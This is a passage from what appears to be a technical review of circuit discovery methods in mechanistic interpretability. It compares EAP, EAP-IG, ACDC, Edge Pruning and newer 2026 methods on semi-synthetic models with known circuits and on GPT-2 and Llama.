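Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and perform only one task each, so a method that succeeds on them may not succeed on larger models. But they argue that a method that can't recover accurate circuits in these models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models.

The language-model results count against this claim. Plain EAP did poorly on the 16 semi-synthetic models, but it had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2's name completion and 0.01 on Llama's. Those scores equal or come close to those of the best methods in Mueller and colleagues' comparison. Exact patching is an even stronger counterexample, if its AUC of 0.28 is a fair measure. None of the four language models is state of the art, but there is no obvious reason why plain EAP would do better on a much larger model.

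The small gradients that Gupta and colleagues blame for EAP's failure suggest the same conclusion. They suspect the gradients are small because the models were trained until they made no errors on either overwriting test. Language models come nowhere near zero errors on ordinary text, so EAP may have failed because of the training procedure and not because the circuits were hard to find. Usable gradients may be an example of what Lindner and colleagues warned about, a feature that some methods need and that ordinary trained models have but purpose-built models lack.

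One can defend the claim by separating correctness from faithfulness. Repeated runs of Edge Pruning on GPT-2 showed that circuits with rather different edges can be about equally faithful, so EAP's circuits in GPT-2 could reproduce the model's behaviour and still contain many wrong edges. This is possible, but it changes the original claim, which was about faithful results, and makes it untestable for now, because no one knows the correct edges of a language model's circuit.

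### Which methods lead now

No single method leads on every measure. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, the version of EAP-IG that interpolates inputs did best on average over the language models. Their results don't include ACDC, so we can't tell from them whether its good results on semi-synthetic models carry over. *Circuit Fingerprints*, from early 2026, still compares against this version of EAP-IG as one of the leading methods.

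A public competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), has since produced higher scores. Three teams entered eight methods. The best CPR scores came from averaging the edge rankings of three versions of EAP with that of Edge Pruning, which the team initialized with EAP-IG's scores to save time. This raised the CPR on GPT-2's name completion to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone and 2.30 for exact patching. Another team did especially well on CMD by resampling the training examples and dropping edges whose estimated effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. Its CMD was 0.01 on Llama's name completion but 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where plain EAP had 0.09. Arad and colleagues list no score on the known-circuit model for any of the new methods, so the results don't show whether the entries that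 lead on faithfulness find the right edges.

New circuit discovery methods appeared in 2026, but none is clearly the best on models with known circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares one of them, CircuitLasso, with EAP-IG on 16 semi-synthetic cases. The two methods made the same average number of errors on 11 cases and differed by at most one edge on the others. EAP-IG averaged about 2.2 errors per model, and three quarters of its errors were true edges that it missed. Lowering the threshold might recover some of these edges but, unlike in a compiled model, could also add false ones.

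The main method in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a neural network on 25 models with known circuits, then uses it to predict which edges belong to the circuits of 16 others. The median AUC on those 16 was 0.946. A second method, which learns a separate edge mask for each model, reached 0.950. The paper describes both as competitive with new runs of ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and SP, without claiming that either is the best.

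Training on known circuits makes transfer a more pressing concern. ACDC applies the same rule to any model, whereas this network learns what a circuit looks like from semi-synthetic examples. If those examples differ systematically from language models, for instance because half of them need only one component, the network could learn that difference as a general property of circuits. The paper limits its conclusions to semi-synthetic models and leaves tests on larger trained models to future work. Those tests would have to rely on measures such as faithfulness.
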